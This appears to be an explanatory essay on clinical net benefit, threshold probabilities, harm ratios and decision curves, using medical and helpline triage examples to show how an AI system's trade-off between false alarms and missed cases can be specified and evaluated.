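# Using clinical net benefit to specify how an AI system should weigh false alarms against missed cases

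## Two kinds of error and why accuracy hides the choice between them

Clinical net benefit is a way of scoring a prediction model by the decisions people would make with it. It comes from medicine, where doctors often have to act before anyone knows whether a patient has the disease, and where treating a healthy person and missing a sick one do different amounts of harm. The user first specifies how many times worse one error is than the other, then weights the errors by that ratio. An AI system that acts on uncertain evidence, whether it screens emergency calls or guesses which of its users are children, makes the same two kinds of error, so its designers also need to specify that ratio.

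Suppose an AI assistant takes calls to a medical helpline and decides which of 1,000 callers to send to emergency care. Fifty of them need it. The helpline can buy either of two systems. System A sends 200 callers, including 48 of the 50. System B sends 60, including 40 of the 50. The case is hypothetical. Every caller falls into one of four groups:

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
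| Sent, and needed to go (true positive) | 48 | 40 |
| Sent, and did not need to go (false positive, or false alarm) | 152 | 20 |
| Not sent, and needed to go (false negative, or missed case) | 2 | 10 |
| Not sent, and did not need to go (true negative) | 798 | 930 |
| Accuracy | 84.6% | 97.0% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, and B's is much higher than A's, even though B leaves ten people with an emergency at home and A leaves two. Accuracy is misleading here partly because emergencies are rare. An assistant that sent nobody would be right about 950 callers and score 95.0%, ten points better than A, while missing everyone who needed help. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the further a condition's frequency is from one half, the easier it is to get high accuracy by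 putting everyone in the larger group.

Choosing A over B finds eight more emergencies but sends 132 more people to hospital unnecessarily, or 16.5 needless trips for each extra emergency found. A buyer should choose A if they think one missed emergency is worse than 16.5 needless trips, and B if they think it is less bad than that. More data about the callers would not settle the matter, because the disagreement is about how bad the errors are. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) pose the same kind of question about a cancer test: is it a good trade to miss three cancers in order to spare 25 people a biopsy? A buyer who ranks the two helpline systems by accuracy settles the trade-off between them without noticing, because accuracy counts every error once and so gives a needless trip the same weight as a missed emergency.

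### The standard measures, on the same callers

Medicine has names for the rates in the table. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition on whom the system acts (48 of 50, or 96%, for A and 40 of 50, or 80%, for B). *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the system leaves alone (798 of 950, or 84.0%, for A and 930 of 950, or 97.9%, for B). Both rates group callers by whether they have the condition, which nobody knows when they call. *Positive predictive value* instead looks only at the people the system sent, and is the share of them who needed to go (24% for A and 67% for B).

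*Prevalence* is how common the condition is, here 5%, and predictive value depends heavily on it, even when the system itself does not change. If half the callers had an emergency and A's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, A would send 480 people who need to go and 80 who do not, and its predictive value would rise to 86%. If only five callers in 1,000 had an emergency, its predictive value would fall to about 3%.

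*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied a model that analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency service. The model computed the probability of a cardiac arrest every second and could alert the dispatcher once that probability passed a preset level. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, 1,110 concerned a confirmed arrest. The model's sensitivity was 85.0%, against 77.5% for the dispatchers, and its specificity was 97.4%, against 99.6%. Because arrests made up under 1% of calls, the lower specificity meant that only 17.8% of the calls the model flagged were arrests, against 55.8% of those the dispatchers flagged. These rates imply an accuracy of about 97.3% for the model and 99.5% for the dispatchers. A dispatcher who never suspected a cardiac arrest would have had an accuracy of 99.3%, higher than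 the model's.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is about 28 ambulances for each extra arrest, the same kind of ratio as the helpline's 16.5. In practice, showing dispatchers the alerts made no significant difference. They recognised 93.1% of arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without. Perhaps they judged that an alert that is wrong four times in five was not worth an ambulance, though they were not asked.

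Like the Copenhagen model, many systems compute a probability for each case and act when it passes a cut-off. A and B could therefore be the same model, with a low cut-off in A and a high one in B. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) compares several cut-offs for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a cut-off of 10%, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 70%. At 31%, which produced the fewest total errors in the paper's data, the figures were 88% and 85%. At 50%, they were 76% and 90%. The cut-off with the fewest errors therefore missed 12 of every 100 cancers, while the 10% cut-off missed three. As Wynants and colleagues point out, a model has no single sensitivity, because sensitivity depends on the cut-off.

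Two further terms describe the probabilities before anyone applies a cut-off. *Discrimination* is how well they rank people who have an emergency above those who do not. Pairing each of the 50 helpline callers who have an emergency with each of the 950 who do not gives 47,500 pairs. If the caller with the emergency has the higher probability in 45,600 of them, the model's area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of discrimination, is 0.96. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. *Calibration* is how closely the probabilities match the actual frequency of emergencies. Of the callers given a probability of 10%, about 10% should turn out to have an emergency. As the crudest check, the 1,000 probabilities should add up to about 50.

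A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible cut-off for surgery. They also report that ADNEX's probabilities were too low in a study of 894 women with ovarian tumours, where 23% more of the tumours were malignant than the model predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, accuracy at the 10% cut-off got markedly worse. The correction put more women above the cut-off, so the model caught more of the cancers and raised more false alarms. That can be an improvement for someone who chose 10% because a missed cancer is much worse than an unneeded operation, even though accuracy fell.

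### Expected utility

Decision theory's standard way to compare actions with uncertain results is to calculate each action's *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rule is to take the action with the higher sum, or the lower one if the values measure harm. Wynants and colleagues give illustrative harms for the four ADNEX outcomes, as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for an unneeded operation and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. For a woman with a 20% probability of cancer, operating has an expected harm of 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and not operating has an expected harm of 0.2 × 95 = 19, so the surgeon should operate. At a probability of 3%, the expected harms are 5.3 and 2.85, so she is better off without the operation. The threshold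 probability is the probability between these two at which both actions are equally good. Any other cut-off leads to some decisions with the higher expected harm.

### Why this is a matter of specification

Setting a cut-off therefore means choosing a trade-off between the two errors, even if nobody states it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) calls decision thresholds "value-laden" for this reason. The choice is often made by default, since many machine learning classifiers use a cut-off of 0.5. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, regard this cut-off as a convention. They find it well justified if the two errors do equal harm and the model is correctly specified, but generally not otherwise. With a cut-off of 0.5, the helpline would keep a caller at home despite a 45% chance of an emergency.

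Choosing the cut-off by formula still means weighing missed emergencies against false alarms. One popular formula is the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0.80 for A and 0.78 for B, so a developer who maximises it will choose A, while one who maximises accuracy will choose B. Each missed emergency lowers sensitivity by 1/50 and each false alarm lowers specificity by 1/950, so one miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. That weighting is defensible for emergencies, but it comes from the proportion of callers who were ill. If emergencies became half as common, a miss would count for about twice as many false alarms, even if no one's opinion of the two errors had changed.

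A threshold can be chosen deliberately and still lack a stated reason. An American guideline recommends annual surveillance for women whose predicted five-year risk of breast cancer is below 0.017, and some form of preventive treatment for women above it. Dominitz and Manski searched the documentation for a rationale and found none. They also thought it odd that the threshold is the same for women of different ages and states of health, since the harm of either error may well differ between them.

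An AI system can leave the weighing of the two errors to the person concerned by reporting only the probability. In a consultation this is often best, and Wynants and colleagues recommend it where doctor and patient have time to talk. They note that emergency medicine leaves little time for deliberation. An AI system that sends the ambulance itself leaves none, so something in the system has to turn the probability into an action.

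In a language model, it can be hard to find what sets the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, because there may be no cut-off to inspect. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the same prompt and the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, and asked which patients needed admission. The prompt did not specify which error was worse. The researchers scored the answers against the physicians' own decisions, so a "miss" here means a disagreement with the physicians. Qwen 3 identified about 79% of the patients whom physicians had admitted and correctly cleared about 57% of the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were about 75% and 76%. A hospital that replaced one model with the other would have changed its admissions policy without anybody deciding to. Different trade-offs do not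 explain all of the variation between models. GPT-5 Instant identified under 25% of the admitted patients and wrongly flagged about 15% of the others, which is not far from guessing.

Newer models make fewer errors of both kinds, but the balance between the two still matters. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health tool gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies and too urgent in 83 of 128 responses to minor complaints. The emergencies came from only four written cases, and an asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a later test on respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its responses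 and too urgent in 5.3%. For Grok 4.1, the rates were 13.3% and 7.3%. The two tests used different cases, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. Even when the two error rates are nearly equal, as with ChatGPT-5.5, the harms can be very unequal. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the risks as asymmetric because advice that is not urgent enough may deprive someone of life-saving treatment, while advice that is too urgent mainly adds to the use of health services.

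The tests developers use to judge their models can also build in a trade-off. A language model that answers when unsure may give a false answer, and one that replies "I don't know" may withhold a correct one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a wrong answer earns the same as "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Developers who optimise for such scores are in effect treating a false answer as no worse than a withheld one, a judgement few of them would endorse. Kalai and colleagues add that when a test does not state how confident a model should be before it answers, no single model will be best in general, except one that is always correct.

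Companies do sometimes say which error they consider worse. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* describes a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI writes, it will take "the safer route" and give the user the version meant for teenagers, and adults will have ways to prove their age. This statement gives the direction of the trade-off but not its size. It is consistent with treating either two or 200 adults as children to avoid treating one child as an adult.

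Anyone who specifies such a system therefore has three tasks. The first is to state the trade-off as a number that the people affected could recognise as their own. The second is to check that the system's decisions match that number, since a designer can write down one trade-off and build another. The third is to keep the number current after launch, as the mix of callers shifts, hospitals fill up and people change their minds about which errors they can accept.

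## The threshold probability and the harm ratio

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975) how to calculate the threshold probability, t, at which a decision-maker is indifferent between acting and not acting. If we know a person's threshold, we can reverse the calculation to find how many times worse they consider a missed case than a false alarm.

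### Deriving the threshold

The benefit of a needed action (B) is how much acting improves outcomes for people who have the condition, compared with not acting. The harm of a needless action (H) is how much acting worsens outcomes for people who do not have it. B and H must be in the same unit, such as deaths per 100 patients. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's reasoning in these terms.

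Suppose a patient has the condition with probability p. Compared with doing nothing, acting brings the benefit B with probability p and the harm H with probability 1 − p. Acting is therefore better on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

At the threshold the two sides are equal, so t × B = (1 − t) × H. Collecting the terms in t gives t × (H + B) = H, and so

t = H / (H + B)

*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) applies this to a patient who may have a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs, and counts only short-term deaths. Of patients with a clot, 10% die without treatment and 2% die if they take anticoagulant drugs. Patients without a clot are safe if untreated, but the drugs cause fatal bleeding in 1% of them. B is therefore 8, H is 1 and the threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%. At that probability, treating 900 patients would save eight of the 100 who have a clot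 and kill eight of the 800 who do not.

The formula uses only two differences between outcomes. Doubling every value would leave the threshold unchanged, and so would recording harms instead of benefits. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives one table in which finding a case is worth 4 and correctly leaving someone alone is worth 1, and an equivalent table in which a missed case has a harm of 4 and a false alarm has a harm of 1. Both imply a threshold of 20%.

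### The harm ratio

Rearranging the same equation gives the *harm ratio*, B/H = (1 − t)/t, which is how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. B measures how bad a missed case is because missing it means losing the benefit of acting. At a probability of 10%, the odds that the patient has the condition are 1 to 9, so someone who is indifferent at 10% considers a missed case nine times worse than a false alarm.

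| Threshold probability | Odds of having the condition | Harm ratio | Most people to act on for each one who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1:99 | 99 | 100 |
| 3% | 1:32 | 32 | 33 |
| 5% | 1:19 | 19 | 20 |
| 10% | 1:9 | 9 | 10 |
| 20% | 1:4 | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 1 | 2 |

The threshold equals 1/(harm ratio + 1). A helpline buyer who thinks one missed emergency is as bad as 16.5 needless trips has a threshold of 1/17.5, or 5.7%.

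The last two columns differ by one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. One of those biopsies is needed and the other nine are unnecessary, so the harm ratio is nine. Some clinical papers print the inverse, 1/9, and call it the "harm to benefit ratio".

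Small differences in the threshold probability change the harm ratio much more at the top of the table, where thresholds are low, than at the bottom. Someone who says they would act at "a few per cent" could mean 2%, which gives a harm ratio of 49, or 5%, which gives 19. The same three-point difference between 47% and 50% hardly changes the ratio.

Converting a threshold into a harm ratio helps to check whether anyone would realistically hold it. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, doubt that many men would demand a 50% risk of prostate cancer before having a biopsy, since that would make a needless biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. They suggest a range of 10% to 40%, or harm ratios from 9 down to 1.5. The 2019 guide sets the upper limit at 20%, probably because it deals only with high-grade cancers,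 which benefit from early treatment, so missing one does the patient more harm. The guide also suggests that a threshold of 2% or 3% would be hard to justify for prostate biopsy but might be plausible for skin cancer, where a biopsy is far less risky.

### The ovarian tumour example

Of the four ADNEX outcomes, Wynants and colleagues assign the highest harm, 95, to a missed cancer, because the diagnosis comes late and a general surgeon or gynaecologist, rather than a specialist cancer unit, may treat the woman. They still assign 15 to a treated cancer, since some women die despite early detection and the treatment itself can do damage. An unneeded operation gets 5 for complications such as blood clots and bowel obstruction, and a benign tumour left alone gets 0 because an ultrasound scan is safe.

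The benefit of a needed operation is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the harm of a needless one is 5 − 0 = 5. The harm ratio is 80/5, or 16 to 1, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Dividing 95 by 5 would give a ratio of 19, which is too high because finding the cancer does not prevent all the harm.

These estimates are rough. Wynants and colleagues say that reliable figures are rarely available and may not hold in another place or year. They note that a needless operation does more harm where waiting lists are long, because it delays treatment for someone who needs it. If the delay raised the operation's harm from 5 to 10, the threshold would be 11%. For the same model, Van Calster and colleagues use a threshold of 10%, which accepts up to nine needless operations for each cancer treated. Van Calster co-wrote both papers, so even people who agree on the method can choose different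 thresholds.

A rough estimate may be enough to decide most cases. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi report in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* that the 1975 paper already defended using the method without exact values. Habbema shows how this works for the blood clot. A doctor who is sure only that the ratio of benefit to harm lies between 5 and 15 can place the threshold between about 6% and 17%. She should treat if the probability of a clot is above that range, but not if it is below. Within the range, considerations other than short-term deaths can decide.

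### What people mistake the threshold for

Wynants and colleagues wrote their paper to correct three myths: that risk groups are more useful than individual probabilities, that a statistician can calculate the best threshold directly from the data, and that the threshold is part of the model.

Sorting people into risk groups discards information. With a cut-off of 31%, a woman with a 30% chance of cancer falls into the same "low-risk" group as a woman with a 1% chance, though she and her doctor might want to manage her case quite differently.

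Any formula that picks a cut-off from the data alone has a built-in assumption about how bad each error is. Minimising the number of errors means treating false alarms and missed cases as equally harmful, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. For ADNEX, however, this method gave a cut-off of 31%. It would have given 50% with perfectly calibrated probabilities and enough data, so the lower figure must come from miscalibration, chance or both. Wynants and colleagues warn that a different sample could produce a different "optimal" threshold.

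Prevalence is another poor choice of cut-off, though it seems natural to call people high-risk if their risk is above average. In the ADNEX data the prevalence was 41%, which as a threshold implies a harm ratio of only 1.4. Raising the cut-off from 6% to 41% would spare 27 of every 100 women with benign tumours an operation, but would miss another 15 of every 100 cancers. Prevalence already affects the decision through each woman's probability of cancer. If cancer became rarer, fewer women would have a risk above 6%, but the reasons for operating at 6% would not change.

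Maximising the Youden index has the same flaw because, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, it implicitly sets the threshold to the prevalence. At the helpline's prevalence of 5%, the index therefore counted one missed emergency as equal to 19 false alarms. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, doubts that a ratio set this way represents what the decision-maker wants. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* reports that the index is still widely used and describes it as giving equal weight to false positives and false negatives. More precisely, it gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, which means equal weight for the two errors only if half the people tested have the condition.

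The right threshold depends on the decision, and one model can inform several decisions. A probability of cancer that is too low to justify surgery may be high enough to justify an MRI scan, because a needless scan does less harm. Opinions about the right threshold for the same decision also change. Wynants and colleagues report that American cardiology guidelines lowered the threshold for treatment to prevent heart disease in 2013, that a US task force later raised it, and that newer analyses found it still too low. Wynants and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model at a range of thresholds.

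Risk aversion can lower or raise the threshold, so a low threshold does not show that a person is generally cautious. *Risk Preferences* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2014) explains that risk aversion lowers the threshold if the treatment is effective, because treating rules out the worst outcome, which is to be ill and untreated. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Sevim and Felder, 2022) points out that the effect reverses when the diagnosis is certain but the treatment might fail, because treatment is then the gamble. The same person might readily take antibiotics for a possible infection and refuse a dangerous operation for a certain illness. An instruction to make an AI system "cautious" is similarly ambiguous, because it could call for a lower or a higher threshold.

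### Why the threshold depends on how well the action works

B is the benefit of acting, so it depends on both the disease and the treatment. If treating ovarian cancer prevented only half as much harm, B would fall from 80 to 40 and the threshold would rise from 6% to 11%, even though the cancer would be just as serious. Similarly, if slower ambulances did less good for the people who needed them, the right threshold for the helpline would be higher.

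The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes a serious side effect, assumed to be as bad as a heart attack, in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, the threshold is a 10% risk of heart attack, because the drug lowers that risk by 1 percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect. If it prevents 20%, the threshold is 5%.

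In cases like this, the formula reduces to the risk of side effects divided by the share of events the drug prevents. Everyone who takes the drug runs the risk of side effects, including people whose event it prevents, so B is the share of events prevented minus that risk. H is the same risk, so adding it to B leaves the share of events prevented. Djulbegovic and colleagues apply this version to rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant, in patients who have already had one clot. In the trial they use, the drug prevented 81.2% of further clots and raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 4.8/81.2, or 5.9%. Of the patients who took a placebo, 7.1% had another clot, so the average patient was above the threshold. If the drug had been half as effective, the threshold would have been 11.8% and the average patient would have been better off without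 it.

The same paper shows how easily the calculation goes wrong when it is unclear what the probability refers to. An analyst who takes "disease" to mean another clot, and then multiplies its harm by the 7.1% chance of another clot, counts that chance twice and gets a threshold of 83%, far above anything guidelines recommend.

Some models predict how much a treatment would lower a person's risk, so their thresholds apply to the reduction in risk. Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, consider a patient who is unsure about a treatment that would lower the risk of an event, such as death or a recurrence of cancer, by five percentage points. For that patient, the event is about 20 times worse than the treatment. A threshold of 5% on the risk itself gives a similar ratio, 19, but can lead to very different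 decisions. For example, a drug that prevents a tenth of events would lower a 30% risk by only three points, so a patient with that risk would be treated under the 5% risk threshold but not under the five-point threshold.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that there are only two actions, that the probabilities are calibrated, and that the right action is the one with the higher expected utility. It also assumes that the consequences are the same for everyone in a class, so that one value of B applies to everyone who has the condition and one value of H to everyone who does not. This last assumption is the weakest. Calibration also fails often, but developers can measure it.

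Pauker and Kassirer themselves dropped the restriction to two actions in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which lets the doctor order a diagnostic test first. This produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the "testing" threshold, tests between the two, and treats immediately above the "test-treatment" threshold. In Habbema's example, an X-ray examination of the veins shows with certainty whether there is a clot but kills 0.2% of patients. The two thresholds are 2.5% and 80%, so the test is the best choice for most uncertain cases, including those near the original threshold of 11.1%. An AI system may have a similar third option if it can ask another question or refer a case to a person.

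The harm ratio follows from a cut-off only if the probabilities are calibrated, as Millard and colleagues stress. Suppose a model's probabilities are all half as high as they should be. A system that acts when the model gives 10% is then acting at a true probability of 20%, so its harm ratio is four, although its designers believe it is nine. The designers can find and correct such an error by comparing the probabilities with actual outcomes.

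Expected utility theory describes actual decisions poorly. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors act at thresholds above or below those the theory prescribes, and some researchers derive the threshold from regret instead. Gouvernet and colleagues add that the theory requires people to rank every possible outcome, which they cannot always do, and that people have difficulty measuring utilities. These are serious objections to using the theory to predict what doctors will do. They are weaker objections to using it to specify what an AI system should do, although utilities are still hard to measure.

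The assumption of equal consequences fails because people differ both in what an action does to them and in how much they mind. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* lets the benefits, harms and costs of treatment vary between patients, so each patient has their own threshold. Differences in values alone can change the threshold substantially. Most patients in the research that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite thought a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which puts the threshold for rivaroxaban at 4.4%. Some thought the two equally bad, which raises it to 5.9%, and others would have accepted 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. A system that treated everyone above 4.4% would deny the drug to a patient from the last group with a 2% risk, who would want it. It would also give the drug to a patient with a 5% risk who minded both outcomes equally and would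 be better off without it. Perfect calibration would not prevent either mistake, and neither would show up in records of who had a clot and who bled.

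## Net benefit and the decision curve

Once someone has chosen a threshold probability, we can score a system by counting the cases it finds and subtracting a penalty for each false alarm. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed this score for medical prediction models in 2006 and called it *net benefit*. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had suggested a similar way of judging predictions in 1884. The threshold determines both whom the system acts on and how much each false alarm counts, so an evaluator needs only the predictions, the outcomes and the threshold.

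### The formula

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of people assessed, including those on whom the system did not act. Missed cases have no separate term because each one already lowers TP. The last factor, t/(1 − t), is the inverse of the harm ratio. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one case.

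The helpline's System A sent 48 callers who needed an ambulance and 152 who did not. At a threshold of 2% the harm ratio is 49, so A's net benefit is 0.048 − 0.152/49 = 0.045. At 10% it is 0.048 − 0.152/9 = 0.031. The same calculation for the alternatives gives:

| Policy | t = 2% | t = 5.7% | t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| System B | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| Send everyone | 0.031 | −0.008 | −0.056 |
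| Send no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is better for a buyer with a threshold of 2%, and B for a buyer with a threshold of 10%. The ranking reverses at 5.7%, where catching one more emergency with A is just worth the 16.5 extra needless trips. At 10%, sending everyone has a negative net benefit, so a buyer with that threshold would rather send no one than send 950 people needlessly to reach the 50 who need help.

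Net benefit is measured in true positives per person. At a threshold of 2%, A has the same net benefit as a system that finds 45 emergencies per 1,000 callers with no false alarms. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer has to convert costs into dollars before subtracting them from income. Similarly, the threshold sets the exchange rate for converting false alarms into true positives before subtracting them.

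The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, which a system reaches by finding every case with no false alarms. A net benefit of 0.045 is therefore close to perfect when 5% of callers have an emergency, but poor when half of them do. Net benefits from populations with different prevalences are not directly comparable.

### The most accurate cut-off can be worse than no model

Wynants and colleagues assigned harms that gave a threshold of 6% and a harm ratio of 16 for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. Their paper also gives the model's sensitivity and specificity at several cut-offs, which is enough to calculate the outcomes for 1,000 women, 410 of whom have cancer. Each needless operation counts 1/16 in every row of the table because moving the cut-off does not change how bad the errors are.

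| Policy | Cancers treated | Needless operations | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 410 | 590 | 41% | 0.373 |
| Cut-off 6% | 402 | 230 | 76% | 0.387 |
| Cut-off 10% | 398 | 177 | 81% | 0.387 |
| Cut-off 20% | 381 | 118 | 85% | 0.374 |
| Cut-off 31% | 361 | 89 | 86% | 0.355 |
| Cut-off 50% | 312 | 59 | 84% | 0.308 |

The 31% cut-off produces the fewest errors, but it has a lower net benefit than operating on everyone. It spares about 500 women a needless operation but leaves 49 more cancers untreated, or roughly ten operations spared for each cancer missed. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 16 times worse than a needless operation would therefore do better to operate on everyone than to use the model at this cut-off.

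The 6% and 10% cut-offs give nearly the same net benefit, so a small mistake in setting the cut-off would reduce it only slightly here. A larger mistake would reduce it a lot, since at 20% the model is about as useful as no model.

When the usual practice is to act on everyone, counting needless actions avoided can be more natural. Multiplying the gain in net benefit by the harm ratio converts it into this unit. At the 6% cut-off, ADNEX gains 0.014 over operating on everyone, and 0.014 × 16 is about 0.23. The model is therefore worth as much as a policy that spared 23 of every 100 women a needless operation without missing any cancers. ADNEX actually spares 36 and misses about one cancer, which is worth nearly the same at this harm ratio.

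### Reading a decision curve

A *decision curve* shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues set out the steps for drawing one in their 2008 paper. The analyst chooses a threshold, classifies as positive everyone whose predicted probability is at or above it, counts the true and false positives, and calculates net benefit. The analyst then repeats this for other thresholds, for any rival models and for the policy of acting on everyone.

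A decision curve plots net benefit on the vertical axis against the threshold on the horizontal axis. The line for acting on no one is flat at zero. The line for acting on everyone starts at the prevalence and falls, crossing zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. To use the plot, a reader finds their own threshold on the horizontal axis and sees which line is highest there.

On the helpline's plot, sending everyone would be best at thresholds below 0.25%, A from 0.25% to 5.7%, B from 5.7% to 67%, and sending no one above 67%. A and B give only yes-or-no answers, so their true and false positives are the same at every threshold and only the weight on false alarms changes. For a model that gives probabilities, the counts also change with the threshold.

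The main example in the 2008 paper is a model for 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy after a blood test. The biopsies found cancer in 192 of them. Using the model was better than biopsying every man at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying none at thresholds up to about 90%. The model therefore did at least as well as either policy from 10% to 40%, the range the paper considers plausible for these patients, and a doctor could not have learned this from an AUC alone.

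Decision curves have confused many readers. The 2019 guide mentions a respected epidemiologist who said he had found at most a couple of people who could explain them, and conference speakers who admitted they did not understand their own slides. The guide suggests thinking of the axes as "preference" and "benefit". A person on the left of the plot worries mainly about the disease, and a person on the right mainly about the intervention.

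The height of the gap between two lines matters only if using a model has downsides that the plot leaves out, such as an invasive test. To account for this harm, the guide suggests asking how many people one would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. The inverse of that number is the *test harm*, which the evaluator subtracts from the model's net benefit. ADNEX's gain of 0.014 would vanish if the answer were about 70, since 1/70 is 0.014. ADNEX mainly needs an ultrasound scan and a blood test, so most people would probably be willing to test many more than 70 people to find one case.

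### Fixing the range in advance

Almost any reasonable model can look good on a decision curve over some range of thresholds. If the seller of System A could pick the range after seeing the results, they would show 1% to 5%, where A beats B throughout. B's seller would show 6% to 20%. Both plots would be correct, but a buyer who saw only one wouldn't know that the other system does better at other thresholds. The evaluator should therefore choose the range before seeing any results, based on how bad the errors are.

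Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the smallest and largest number of false positives that someone could sensibly tolerate to find one true positive. They think that a very risk-averse person might set a threshold as low as 1% for ovarian surgery, and that the upper limit on the threshold for severe illness rarely exceeds 50%.

Researchers can still legitimately report the range of thresholds where a model is useful, provided nobody mistakes it for the range that matters. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* compared several models with the eligibility rules of a large American screening trial. The models did better at thresholds from roughly 0.1% to 16.7%, so they are useful to anyone who thinks missing a detectable lung cancer is between 5 and 999 times worse than screening one person needlessly. That range includes most people's views, but readers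 still have to check that it includes their own.

### Regret and the scores used in machine learning

Machine learning researchers seldom report net benefit, though several of their usual scores are close relatives of it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, connect them through *regret*, the expected cost of a system's errors compared with perfect decisions. If FN is the number of missed cases,

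regret = t × FP/n + (1 − t) × FN/n

and

net benefit = prevalence − regret/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, System A's regret is 0.1 × 0.152 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.017. Dividing this by 0.9 gives 0.019, and subtracting that from the prevalence of 0.05 gives a net benefit of 0.031, as before. For any one threshold and population, the system with the highest net benefit is therefore the one with the lowest regret.

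Accuracy fits the same scheme, since it equals one minus twice the regret at a threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues take their interpretation of AUC from the statistician David Hand. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, its AUC reflects its average regret over many thresholds, with the most weight on thresholds near which the model's own predictions cluster. Comparing two models by AUC may therefore mean judging them by different trade-offs that nobody chose.

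*Proper scoring rules* are also related to net benefit. They score predicted probabilities in such a way that forecasters can expect to do best by reporting their honest estimates. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It equals twice the average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. (The theorem in the main text of Flores and colleagues omits the "twice", but the proof in their appendix includes it. The factor doesn't affect rankings.) *Log loss*, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, is also a weighted total of regret, but puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

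In 2017 Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the Brier score does not measure clinical usefulness, because it includes thresholds that no clinician would consider. In the helpline example, if A and B give only yes-or-no answers, which count as probabilities of 1 and 0, the Brier score equals the error rate, 0.154 for A and 0.030 for B. B scores much better, although anyone with a threshold below 5.7% should prefer A.

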